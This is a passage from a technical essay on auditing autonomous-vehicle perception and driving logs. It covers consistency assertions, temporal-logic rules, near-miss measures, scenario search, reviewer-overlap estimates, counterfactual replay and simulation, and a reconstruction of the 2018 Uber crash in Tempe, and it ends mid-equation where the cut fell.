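Some errors can be found without reference labels. Suppose a detector that runs ten times a second reports a parked car in frames 1 to 14, nothing in frames 15 and 16, and the car again from frame 17. A parked car does not leave and return within a fifth of a second, so unless something passed in front of the car, the detector almost certainly missed it in those two frames. A short program can find every such gap in a year of logs.

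Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. Programmers have long put assertions in their code to check conditions that ought to hold. A *model assertion* is such a check for a network, written as a function that takes the network's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with zero meaning no detected error.

Four of their assertions concern road scenes:

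- *flicker* fires when an object disappears and soon returns;
- *appear* fires when an object is present only for a moment;
- *multibox* fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily;
- *agree* fires when a lidar detection, projected onto the camera image, has no matching camera detection.

The researchers tried the flicker, appear and multibox assertions on night-time video from a street camera, using a detector trained on still photographs. They tried the agree assertion on nuScenes, a public driving dataset with camera images and lidar. Each assertion took no more than 60 lines of code. For each one, they randomly selected 50 cases it had flagged and checked by hand whether the network was wrong. The network was wrong in 96% of the flicker cases, 88% of the appear cases, 100% of the multibox cases and 98% of the agree cases.

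These are good results, but with only 50 cases, an observed 88% is compatible with a true figure between about 76% and 94%. More importantly, the figures measure what share of the flags were real errors, so they don't tell an auditor how many errors went unflagged. If a network never detects a particular pedestrian, its output is steady, and none of the three checks on a single detector will flag the miss. The flicker check also needs closely spaced frames. The researchers didn't use it on nuScenes because two samples a second were too few, and an auditor would have the same problem with a log that keeps only every fifth frame.

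Consistency checks can find errors that a reviewer who looked only at uncertain detections would miss. In the street video, some of the flagged errors had higher confidence than about 94% of all detections. A learned network may make such high-confidence errors in situations that its training data misrepresented.

When camera and lidar disagree, the auditor knows that at least one output is wrong but not which. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about camera and radar. It suggests predicting the current scene from previous frames and the vehicle's own movement to help decide which sensor to trust. After a mission, an auditor can also use later frames. If both sensors missed an object, however, there is no disagreement to investigate.

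Someone has to choose the limits for hand-written assertions and decide which flags are most serious. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues tried to learn both from existing labels with *learned observation assertions*. Their program, Fixy, learns how common each box volume and speed is for each type of object. It can then rank the places where a network reports a plausible object but human labellers marked nothing.

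In their worked example, the network detects a truck in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. Fixy might give these values likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, so the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

A higher score means the object looks more like an ordinary truck, so its missing label is more likely to be an error. To look for false detections instead, the user inverts the likelihoods so that the least plausible objects come first.

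In the Lyft scenes where the team found errors, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates were real omissions from the labels. The figure for a hand-written consistency assertion was 32% with its flags in random order and 39% with the most confident detections first. In the scene with 24 unlabelled objects, Fixy found 18. The team also looked for the network's own errors in five scenes, after removing those that hand-written assertions could find. There, 82% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 42% for a method that picks uncertain detections.

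The figure of 18 out of 24 comes from a single scene, so it is a weak guide to how much Fixy misses elsewhere. Because Fixy learns what is normal from past labels, it may flag a truck with an unusually large load as an error and miss mistakes that labellers routinely make.

Later checks use other kinds of consistency. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a check that compares plans made from stereo cameras with plans made from a supervisory sensor. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared the outputs of several models. In a rainy night-time scene, the models' confidence in a stop sign rose and then dropped. An auditor who saw this in a log would have good reason to look at the images, even if the vehicle had stopped correctly.

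### Checking the drive against written rules

The vehicle's driving can be wrong even if its detections are consistent. To check the driving automatically, engineers can write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements are inequalities, such as "the gap to the car ahead is at least 8 metres". Operators then state when an inequality has to hold. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sets out the formal definitions, and two of the operators are enough for many traffic rules:

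- *Always* φ, written G φ, means that φ is true at every moment in the chosen interval.
- φ *until* ψ, written φ U ψ, means that ψ becomes true at some moment in the interval and that φ stays true up to then.

With "until", an auditor can express a rule such as "stay stopped until the crossing is clear".

A rule in this form also has a *robustness score*, which *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes as a measure of how strongly a recorded path satisfies the rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin over time:

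ρ = minₜ (*d*(*t*) − 8),

where *d*(*t*) is the gap in metres. Suppose the log has gaps of 12, 9, 7 and 8 metres. The margins are 4, 1, −1 and 0, so the score is −1 metre. The vehicle broke the rule, and at its worst it was one metre too close.

An auditor can use such scores to sort thousands of missions and watch the worst ones first. But a score based only on the worst moment ignores duration. A vehicle that was at 7 metres for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stayed there for a minute, and a single bad distance reading can put a harmless mission at the top of the list.

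To compute the "until" score, the program considers each moment when the crossing might count as clear and takes the smaller of two values, the clearance at that moment and the lowest "stopped" margin before it. The score is the highest of these results. Clearance is in metres and the "stopped" margin is in metres per second, so someone has to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which missions score worst.

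A recording can also be too short to show whether a vehicle followed a rule. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) notes that the usual definitions assume a record long enough to evaluate the operators. If a recorder saves seven seconds and the pedestrian is still crossing when the recording ends, ψ never becomes true, so a vehicle that waited correctly fails the rule under the standard definition. The auditor needs a separate convention for rules whose outcome the recording doesn't include.

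The most serious failure comes from errors in the inputs. In the example, suppose that perception lost the car ahead after the second reading and the next vehicle it detected was 40 metres away. The logged gaps would be 12, 9, 40 and 40 metres, and the score would be +1. Missing the car would cause the vehicle to drive too close and also let it pass the check. A false object would make a safe drive appear dangerous. To find out whether the vehicle actually kept its distance, an auditor has to calculate the gaps from reference labels.

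### Near misses

Rules need someone to decide in advance what the vehicle should have done. Near-miss measures only ask how close it came to a collision. *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂),

where *v*₁ is the speed of the following vehicle and *v*₂ that of the one ahead. For the hazard that the safety monitor missed in Salako and Muhammad's example, the result is 2.9 seconds. An auditor might review every event in which this falls below 1.5 seconds.

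Analysts calculate time to collision as if neither vehicle will change speed, so it misses some obviously dangerous driving. If one car follows two metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second, the time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing. For crossing paths, analysts often use *post-encroachment time*, which runs from the moment one road user leaves a spot to the moment the other arrives there. If a pedestrian steps out of the vehicle's path at 10.0 seconds and the vehicle reaches that point at 10.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

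A near miss does not always mean the vehicle made an error, since another driver may have cut in and the vehicle may have responded well. Some errors, such as a phantom stop on an empty road, produce no near miss. Measures such as time to collision also have the same weakness as the distance rule when they are calculated from the vehicle's own object list. A pedestrian the network never detected has no time to collision, and a false detection straight ahead can have an alarmingly short one.

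### Searching for a known kind of event

An auditor who has found one suspicious event can look for others like it using *scenario search*, which finds recordings that fit a description. The older method is to write a database query, which is hard for events with several stages. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) gives the example of a truck that cuts off a car and makes it brake hard. A program can find cases where a truck changes lanes and a nearby car brakes soon afterwards, but a person still has to judge whether the truck caused the braking.

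Language models can now write these programs. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this with 10,000 descriptions of events in 1,000 driving logs. For each description, a language model combined functions from a supplied set of 28, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "changing lanes", into a program that searched the positions and movements of the objects in the log.

The experiment also shows how much faulty perception can damage a search. With the dataset's human-made tracks, this approach scored 64.8 out of 100 on a measure of whether it found the right objects at the right times. It scored 50.1 with tracks from the best automatic tracker tested. Even the higher score was far from perfect, so some of the difficulty lay in turning the descriptions into programs. The approach also failed on queries about weather and lighting because none of the basic functions covered them,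 which is a serious gap for someone checking whether a network misses pedestrians in low sun.

Systems from 2026 address some of these problems. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) identifies missing detections, wrong headings, broken tracks and mixed-up identities as obstacles. It adds functions that use a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to examine the camera images. It also runs each search program on real logs and uses the results to fix mistakes. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises the search program, and a vision-language model then removes false matches from the results.

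That last check saves reviewers a lot of time, but it only affects events that the program has already found. If the program missed half the relevant events, the final list will still lack them and may look convincing. Language models also make mistakes that are easy to overlook. Davidson and colleagues found that a model asked for bicycles in front of a car might write a program that finds a car in front of bicycles. An auditor should test each program on a few recordings with known answers before treating an empty result as evidence.

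*Similarity search* starts from an example instead of a description. A network converts each scene into an embedding, and the computer returns the scenes whose embeddings are closest to the example's. This is useful when an auditor can't say exactly what makes an event unusual. But the closest scenes may resemble the example only in appearance. An auditor who starts from the Motional stop beside the cone might get hundreds of scenes with cones, even though the cone had nothing to do with the stop.

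A related test in *RefAV* gives some reason for caution. Davidson and colleagues compared the embedding of each object's image with the embedding of the written description. With automatic tracks, this scored 17.2, lower than the 19.2 they got by keeping every object of the right type. They attribute the low score to the images, which showed only the object and not the road users around it or its movement over time. Embeddings of whole video clips may do better, but if they come from the network under audit, they may leave out an object that the network ignored.

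Developers can also train a *failure classifier* on past missions that reviewers marked as good or bad, then use it to score new ones. It can combine many weak signs that nobody would think to write into a rule, such as a slight hesitation with a drop in confidence. It works best on failures like those in its examples. If those examples come from missions that were archived because the vehicle braked hard, the classifier will learn to recognise hard braking and may give a good score to a mission in which the vehicle drove smoothly past a pedestrian it hadn't detected. Retraining it on the events it flagged can make this worse, because reviewers never see the ones it didn't flag.

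### Looking at random

In random sampling, the auditor picks moments at random from all the missions and has people review them against the best available reference labels. Unlike the searches above, this does not depend on someone's idea of what an error looks like or on examples of earlier errors.

Reviewing a random sample of frames is a very inefficient way to find rare errors. If one frame in 10,000 contains an error, a reviewer who checks 1,000 random frames has roughly one chance in ten of seeing any. It takes about 30,000 frames to raise that chance to 95%. But a random sample is the best check on the other methods. Suppose automatic checks flag 50 errors in a million frames, and reviewers then find three more in 3,000 random unflagged frames. That rate implies about 1,000 unflagged errors in the whole set. An estimate from three cases is very rough, but it is enough to show that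 the automatic checks missed most of the errors.

The sample has to come from everything the vehicles did, so sampling works poorly on an archive that kept only the moments around a trigger. It also misses errors the reviewers can't recognise.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

If two people review the same recordings separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors they both missed. Carl Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show how it applies to any search by two people for a finite number of items. The formula is

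*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, *m* is the number that both found, and *N* is the estimated total.

Suppose Anna finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, including 20 that Anna also found. Ben found 20 of Anna's 40, so he seems to find about half of all the errors. If his 30 are half of the total, the total is 60. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

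With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Webster and Kemp derive a more exact version by first assuming that all totals are equally likely. For Anna and Ben, it gives an average of about 13 missed errors, with a standard deviation of about 7. The calculation also requires a record of which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) covers the harder case in which inspectors kept only their separate totals, and explains why information about the defects found by both should give more precise estimates.

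With a larger group, an auditor can estimate the total number of errors from how many only one person reported. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses a method that ecologists developed for counting species. Suppose a group makes 200 correct reports of 50 different errors, and 20 of those errors have only one report each. The method estimates that the group has found 1 − 20/200, or 90%, of the errors, with easily found errors counting for more. Dividing 50 by 0.9 gives about 56 errors in total. False reports would distort this estimate, because a reviewer's mistake usually looks like a real error that only one reviewer noticed.

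The two-reviewer formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same obscure ones. This makes the overlap *m* too large and the estimated total *N* too small. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each will find 50, and they will have 34 in common. The formula gives a total of about 74, which is roughly a quarter too low.

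A complete blind spot is worse. If Anna and Ben both work from the vehicle's object list, neither can find a pedestrian who isn't on it. If there were 40 such omissions in addition to the 60 errors they can see, their counts would still be 40, 30 and 20. They would estimate that 10 errors remained when the real number was 50.

Using different kinds of reviewer can help. In Kang, Arechiga and colleagues' data, a motorcycle close to the car was visible for less than a second between other vehicles. The commercial labellers and an internal audit both missed it, but Fixy found it because a lidar network had detected it. Two people watching the same video at normal speed would probably both miss such a motorcycle, and because their results agreed, the formula would give a low estimate of the errors left to find.

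## Replaying a mission to ask what would have happened

An auditor with a perfect account of a scene may still be unable to say whether the vehicle did the right thing. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second with a car 20 metres behind it, while a cyclist approaches from a side street at 5 metres per second. Two seconds into the recording, the vehicle starts braking at 3 metres per second squared, and it stops 7.5 metres short of the point where it would cross the cyclist's path. One second after the vehicle starts braking, the cyclist begins to slow and the driver behind begins to brake. The cyclist stops at the line, and the driver stops 5 metres from the vehicle's bumper.

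Whether the vehicle needed to brake depends on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. If the vehicle had held its speed and the cyclist had kept riding, both would have reached the crossing point five seconds into the recording. She stopped, but perhaps only because the braking made her notice the vehicle. The auditor could rule that out if she had started to slow before the vehicle did. She didn't, so the recording fits both that explanation and the possibility that she would have stopped anyway.

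The synthetic log in Salako and Muhammad's paper shows how much an audit can depend on the auditor's reconstruction of what would have happened without an intervention. In one entry, their safety monitor intervenes with an object 23.1 metres away and closing at 7.5 metres per second, and the intervention is labelled correct. In the next, the object is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the intervention is labelled a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad assume that such labels are credible and do not model uncertainty about them. Their example has only two false alarms in 50,000 decisions, so one wrong label could change that count by half.

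### Open-loop replay

In *open-loop replay*, the auditor feeds recorded inputs to the software and compares its outputs, without letting those outputs change what happens next. For the cyclist, the steps are:

1. Load the release that was running, and start several seconds before the event so that the software can build up its memory of the scene.
2. Feed in one set of recorded sensor readings and save the outputs, such as the object list and the planned path.
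3. Feed in the next recorded readings, whatever path the software has just planned.
4. Compare the saved outputs with the mission log and with the reference labels.

Comparing the re-run with the log shows whether the re-run is faithful, and a faithful re-run requires more than the weights and the sensor data. If the re-run is faithful, the auditor can see when the network first detected the cyclist, where it predicted she would go, and whether the planner again commands braking at two seconds.

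Open-loop replay can't show what would have happened without the braking. Suppose the auditor changes the planner so that the vehicle keeps its speed at two seconds instead of braking. The recorded readings after that still come from a vehicle that was slowing down. By four seconds, the recorded camera is 6 metres behind where the simulated vehicle should be, and the speed reading is 6 metres per second too low. The planner is now processing readings that its own commands would not have produced, so its later outputs are poor evidence of what it would have done.

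### Closed-loop re-simulation

In *closed-loop re-simulation*, the auditor rebuilds the event in a simulator where the vehicle's actions change what follows. At each step, the simulator computes

*aₜ* = π(*oₜ*), *sₜ₊₁* = *T*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*), *oₜ₊₁* = *R*(*sₜ₊₁*).

Here π is the policy, *o* the sensor input, *a* the action and *s* the state of the whole scene. The function *T* computes how the vehicle and everyone around it move, and *R* computes what the sensors would pick up from the new position. Open-loop replay uses only the first equation and takes every *o* from the recording.

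In the cyclist example, the auditor sets up the scene as it was just before the two-second mark and lets the changed planner choose an action. The simulator moves the vehicle and the other road users forward by a tenth of a second, generates new sensor readings and sends them to the planner. It repeats this until the event is over. Some simulators skip generating sensor readings (*R*) and give the planner a correct object list instead, which makes the run useless for auditing perception.

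It makes sense to run the simulation first with nothing changed. If the simulated vehicle doesn't stop where the real one did, the simulator is inaccurate, and the same error would distort any counterfactual. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company uses a closed test course to check that its simulated hard braking matches the real vehicle's. The same document describes the reactions of people around the vehicle as critical to whether a simulated event ends in a collision, but a test course is not much help in checking how those reactions are simulated.

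The simplest way to simulate other people is to keep them on their recorded paths. In the run without braking, the cyclist stops at the line as she did in the recording, and the vehicle drives past her without a collision. The auditor can't learn from this run whether she would have stopped if the vehicle hadn't braked, because her stop was copied from the recording. The result can therefore make the braking look unnecessary even if it was needed.

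### A rear-end collision that replay creates

Replaying recorded paths can also produce simulated collisions that would not have happened. Suppose the auditor re-simulates the event with the vehicle braking at zero seconds instead of two, to test whether detecting the cyclist earlier would have helped. The vehicle now stops after 37.5 metres.

The recorded car behind continues at 15 metres per second until three seconds, because that is when its driver braked on the day. Until then, the gap between the two is

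20 − 1.5*t*² metres,

which leaves 6.5 metres at three seconds. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, with the car behind travelling 9 metres per second faster. It hits the vehicle 0.7 seconds later. On paper, a better detector has caused a serious rear-end collision.

A real driver would have responded to the brake lights. If the driver behind reacts after τ seconds and brakes as hard as the vehicle, the final gap is 20 − 15τ metres. With the one-second reaction in the recording, the gap is 5 metres, the same as on the road. The vehicles collide only if the driver takes longer than about 1.3 seconds to react.

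### Models of other road users

The usual repair is to replace the recorded car with a model that reacts. One of the simplest is the Intelligent Driver Model, which dates from 2000. It sets a following car's acceleration by

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead, *s*\* the gap it tries to keep and *a* its greatest acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply it eases off near the target speed. On a clear road the last term almost vanishes and the car speeds up to *v*₀. When the gap falls below *s*\*, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

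A car driven by this formula is never distracted and reacts at once. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches in nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of real driving. They found recorded traffic too aggressive, because it does not react to the simulated vehicle, and traffic driven by the formula too passive, because it keeps strictly to the centre of its lane. They also noticed that objects appear suddenly when the simulated vehicle gets ahead of the recorded one.

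They also had the simulated vehicle follow the human driver's actual path, which provides a check against reality. The vehicle scored 94 out of 100 with recorded traffic and 80 with model traffic. Only the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles differed between the two runs, so the model traffic lowered the score of a real drive by 14 points. An auditor who re-simulated that drive and saw only the lower score might blame the driver.

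More detailed models include a delay before the response. In Waymo's models, described below, braking or swerving starts after a response time and stays within human limits. The company fits these models to data from real collisions and near misses.

### Rebuilding what the sensors would have picked up

Engineers generate camera images from a new position by reconstructing the scene from the recording. A common method, *Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as a great many soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones, and can then render the scene from places the camera never went. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a simulator, AlpaSim, that uses neural rendering of this general kind to supply realistic sensor data throughout a closed-loop run.

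Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much a network's output changes when it gets rendered images instead of real ones. They tested a planner trained only on real images, using real views and rendered copies of the same views. Its perception score, for marking out road, pavement and vehicles, fell from 46.0 to 37.6 on the copies, but its planning score hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.0. When they shifted the viewpoint, the perception score stayed about the same, at 36.9, but the planning score dropped to 44.2. They attribute most of that drop to the planner's trouble with unfamiliar positions rather than to the rendering.

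That reading seems fair for their purpose of scoring planners over hundreds of scenes. The gap matters more in an audit of perception. If the network misses the cyclist in a rendered image, the fall from 46.0 to 37.6 is a good reason to doubt that it would have missed her in a real one. The team also left out reconstructions that looked poor and scenes with water droplets or flare on the lens, which an auditor would need when investigating a failure in rain or low sun.

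A *learned world model* replaces the traffic model and the renderer with one network, trained to predict the next sensor readings from earlier ones and the vehicle's action. An auditor can test it by supplying the first seconds of a recording and the actions the vehicle took, then comparing the prediction with the rest of the recording. This test doesn't show whether the model is accurate for actions the vehicle didn't take, which are the ones a counterfactual replay has to simulate.

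*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) shows that if a policy never takes an action in a given situation, no number of logs can establish the result of that action without further assumptions. If every vehicle in a fleet brakes for cyclists at side streets, no log shows what happens when a vehicle drives on. A world model trained on those logs will still produce a smooth video of it. The paper proposes spending a limited budget on trials of the missing actions. In tests that included driving scenes from Waymo's public motion data, adding these trials gave better estimates of a policy's performance than the logs alone. A trial of driving on when a cyclist is present would have to use a dummy on a test track, which would not show how a person reacts.

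### What would have followed a takeover

The best-known published use of counterfactuals on real missions comes from Waymo. When a safety driver takes over, the recording no longer shows what the software would have done. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reconstructed this for takeovers during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019.

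For each takeover, they took the software release that had been running, gave it the vehicle's last position and motion and the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated vehicle overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded path with a modelled reaction and checked again.

Their example resembles the rear-end one above. The vehicle slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the vehicle keeps slowing and the car behind, replayed as recorded, runs into it. The reaction model lets the driver behind brake.

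More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The vehicles had 20 real contacts, and 27 takeovers ended in simulated contact. Two of the real contacts came after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so the team counted them by their simulated outcome. The published total of 47 therefore consists of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The team expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those happened only in simulation.

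The results therefore depend a good deal on the reaction models. In one simulated event, a car came the wrong way down the road late at night and hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. The team assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because the driving suggested that they were impaired or exhausted. The assumption is reasonable, but if the team had modelled a more alert driver, the total might not have included this collision.

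The procedure Schwall and colleagues describe is also biased. They model a person's reaction only if the simulated vehicle overlaps with the recorded path, so the models can remove a collision but can't add one. If a safety driver had braked for the cyclist when the software was about to drive on, the recorded cyclist would have stopped at the line, and the method would have counted no contact without modelling the possibility that she might have ridden out.

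The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis with other assumptions. The published results also use one fixed reaction to each situation for simplicity, although the team notes that different drivers could respond in a range of ways. The team calls such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

Researchers who work entirely in a simulator can avoid part of this problem. Salako and Muhammad describe a study by Terrosi and colleagues, who first recorded runs with the safety monitor switched off and then replayed them with it on. The first runs show directly what happens without the monitor's intervention. On a public road, nobody can responsibly skip braking to see whether the cyclist stops.

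### Whether open-loop scores predict driving

Closed-loop runs are slow and depend on all these models, so developers often score planners open-loop on thousands of recorded scenes. The traditional score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

A network's steering error on recorded drives is a poor guide to how well it drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared their errors on recorded drives with how often they completed a trip. The correlation was only 0.39, where 1 would mean that error predicted success perfectly. It rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included views from cameras angled to the left and right, which are closer to what a car's camera records when the car has drifted off course. Two of the networks had similar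 average errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. A replay showed that the second network made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which was not apparent from its average error.

Dauner and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could move in opposite directions. A network that received only its own motion and the centre line of the route, with no information about other road users, got the best open-loop score in their comparison, 86, but scored 54 or less in closed-loop simulation. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 open-loop and 76 or 77 closed-loop. When the team cut the model's acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose by 10 points, while its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

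Later open-loop tests score the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human path. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the planner real sensor data once and asks for a four-second path. It then moves the vehicle along that path in a simplified overhead view, with everyone else on their recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12,

where each term runs from 0 to 1. NC falls to zero if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. The rest rewards time to collision, progress and comfort. Across 151 planners, this tracked closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did. It does not blame the vehicle for being hit from behind, which conveniently ignores false collisions like the one in the example. It also ignores the main danger of a phantom stop.

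Cao and colleagues' *pseudo-simulation*, the basis of the second version of NAVSIM, adds another stage. Before testing any planner, they render views from a spread of positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner makes one plan from the real images, then another from each rendered view. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the other plans' scores, with the most weight given to views nearest the end of the first plan. If the first plan scores 0.9, and the plans from two rendered views with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 score 1 and 0, the final score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A planner that drives well only from the human's position therefore loses points. The test needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run.

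In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead collected published results from NAVSIM and from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The table gives the main correlations, with signs set so that a positive value means planners with better open-loop results also drove better.

| Study | Open-loop measure | Planners | Correlation with closed-loop driving |
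|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | 45 | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | 45 | 0.77 |
| Cao and colleagues | One-stage simulation score | 83 | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | Two-stage pseudo-simulation | 83 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance from human path | 7 | 0.36 (ranks, not significant) |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 (ranks) |

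The last figure is high, but with only eight planners, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive had the best collision and lane scores of the eight and came third on NAVSIM but only fifth in Bench2Drive, apparently because it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 Waymo report in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures had a regular relationship within one family of networks but not across different families.

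Every driving result in the table comes from a simulator. Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation with driving on real roads, and the simulator they used for comparison has the passive traffic that Dauner and colleagues criticised. The correlations also compare averages over many scenes. That suits a developer choosing between planners, but an auditor has a narrower problem, and a test that ranks 83 planners well can still give the wrong answer about an encounter with one cyclist.

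### Reporting a range

For a single event, the auditor can run the simulation with several plausible reactions and report all the results. In the example where the vehicle brakes two seconds earlier, the unknowns are how soon the driver behind reacts and how hard that driver brakes. Nine combinations give these results:

| Reaction time | Brakes at 3 m/s² | Brakes at 4.5 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
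|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m to spare | 15.5 m to spare | 17.0 m to spare |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 3.9 m/s | 9.9 m to spare | 13.3 m to spare |
| 2.0 s | Hits at 6.0 m/s | 2.5 m to spare | 8.0 m to spare |

A sound finding would be that earlier braking probably avoids a collision, but that a slow driver who brakes gently would hit the vehicle at up to about 6 metres per second. The nine combinations are not equally likely, so two collisions in nine runs do not mean a 22% risk. To estimate the probability of a collision, the auditor would have to weight the combinations using data on how real drivers respond, and should say where those data come from.

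If the vehicle had not braked, the two main possibilities are that the cyclist would have stopped and it would have passed safely, or that she would have kept riding and it would have hit her at 15 metres per second. If recordings of other cyclists at the same junction suggest that 49 in 50 stop, the braking was probably unnecessary, but it was still the right decision because the vehicle could not know whether she would stop. An auditor who writes only "unnecessary braking" reports the more likely outcome as if it were certain. If the developer uses that label as training data, the next release may learn to drive on every time, including when the cyclist does not stop.

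## Tracing a failure to a component

Once an auditor has found that the vehicle did the wrong thing, they still have to find the component that failed so that the developer knows what to repair. The auditor usually looks for a *root cause*, the earliest fault whose correction would have prevented the failure. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which investigators reconstructed in unusual detail, is a good reason to doubt the term's implication that every failure has exactly one root cause.

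### Tempe, second by second

The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times below come from summaries of its findings by Smart Cities Dive, DeepLearning.AI (*Blind Spot*) and IEEE Spectrum (*NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*).

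| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected her, but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | Changed her label several times and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 s | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, dropped the plan, and held back braking for one second |
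| 0.2 s | Began to slow gradually and alerted the operator |

The restarts explain why the system kept treating a moving woman as stationary. Software needs an object's positions at several moments to predict where the object is going. Each time the label changed, the system lost her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. It also did not account for people crossing there, because there was no crosswalk.

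The one-second delay was deliberate. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's engineers had added it to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The cost in this crash was high. At 40 mph, the speed *Blind Spot* gives for that moment, the car was about 21 metres from her. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 mph. Braking equally hard after the delay would have reduced it only to about 37 mph. (This ignores the time brakes take to reach full force.)

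The summaries disagree about when the alert came. IEEE Spectrum puts it during the one-second delay, while *Blind Spot* puts it at the end, which would have left the operator a fifth of a second to react. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

It is hard to say which component failed. A steady, correct label would probably have preserved the motion history and given the car time to brake. A tracker that kept the history when the label changed would probably have done the same, even with the same wrong labels. Without the delay, the crash would probably have been less severe, and an attentive operator might have prevented it. The perception system produced the labels, but restarting the history and delaying the response were design decisions that an engineer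 could have found by reading the code.

The NTSB named the operator as the probable cause and listed Uber, the state of Arizona and Herzberg herself as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green calls that choice inexplicable, because the NTSB explains in the same report that an operator will inevitably lose vigilance after 72 routine trips round a test route. The objection seems right for an audit, because an audit needs to find everything worth changing and ranking blame can distract from that.

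Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had made extensive changes, so even if that is true, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Replacing one output at a time

To separate the candidates, an auditor can replace one component's output with a corrected one, re-run the event and see whether the failure disappears. In a modular system, the chain is roughly

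*p* = *P*(*x*), *r* = *R*(*p*), *a* = *L*(*r*),

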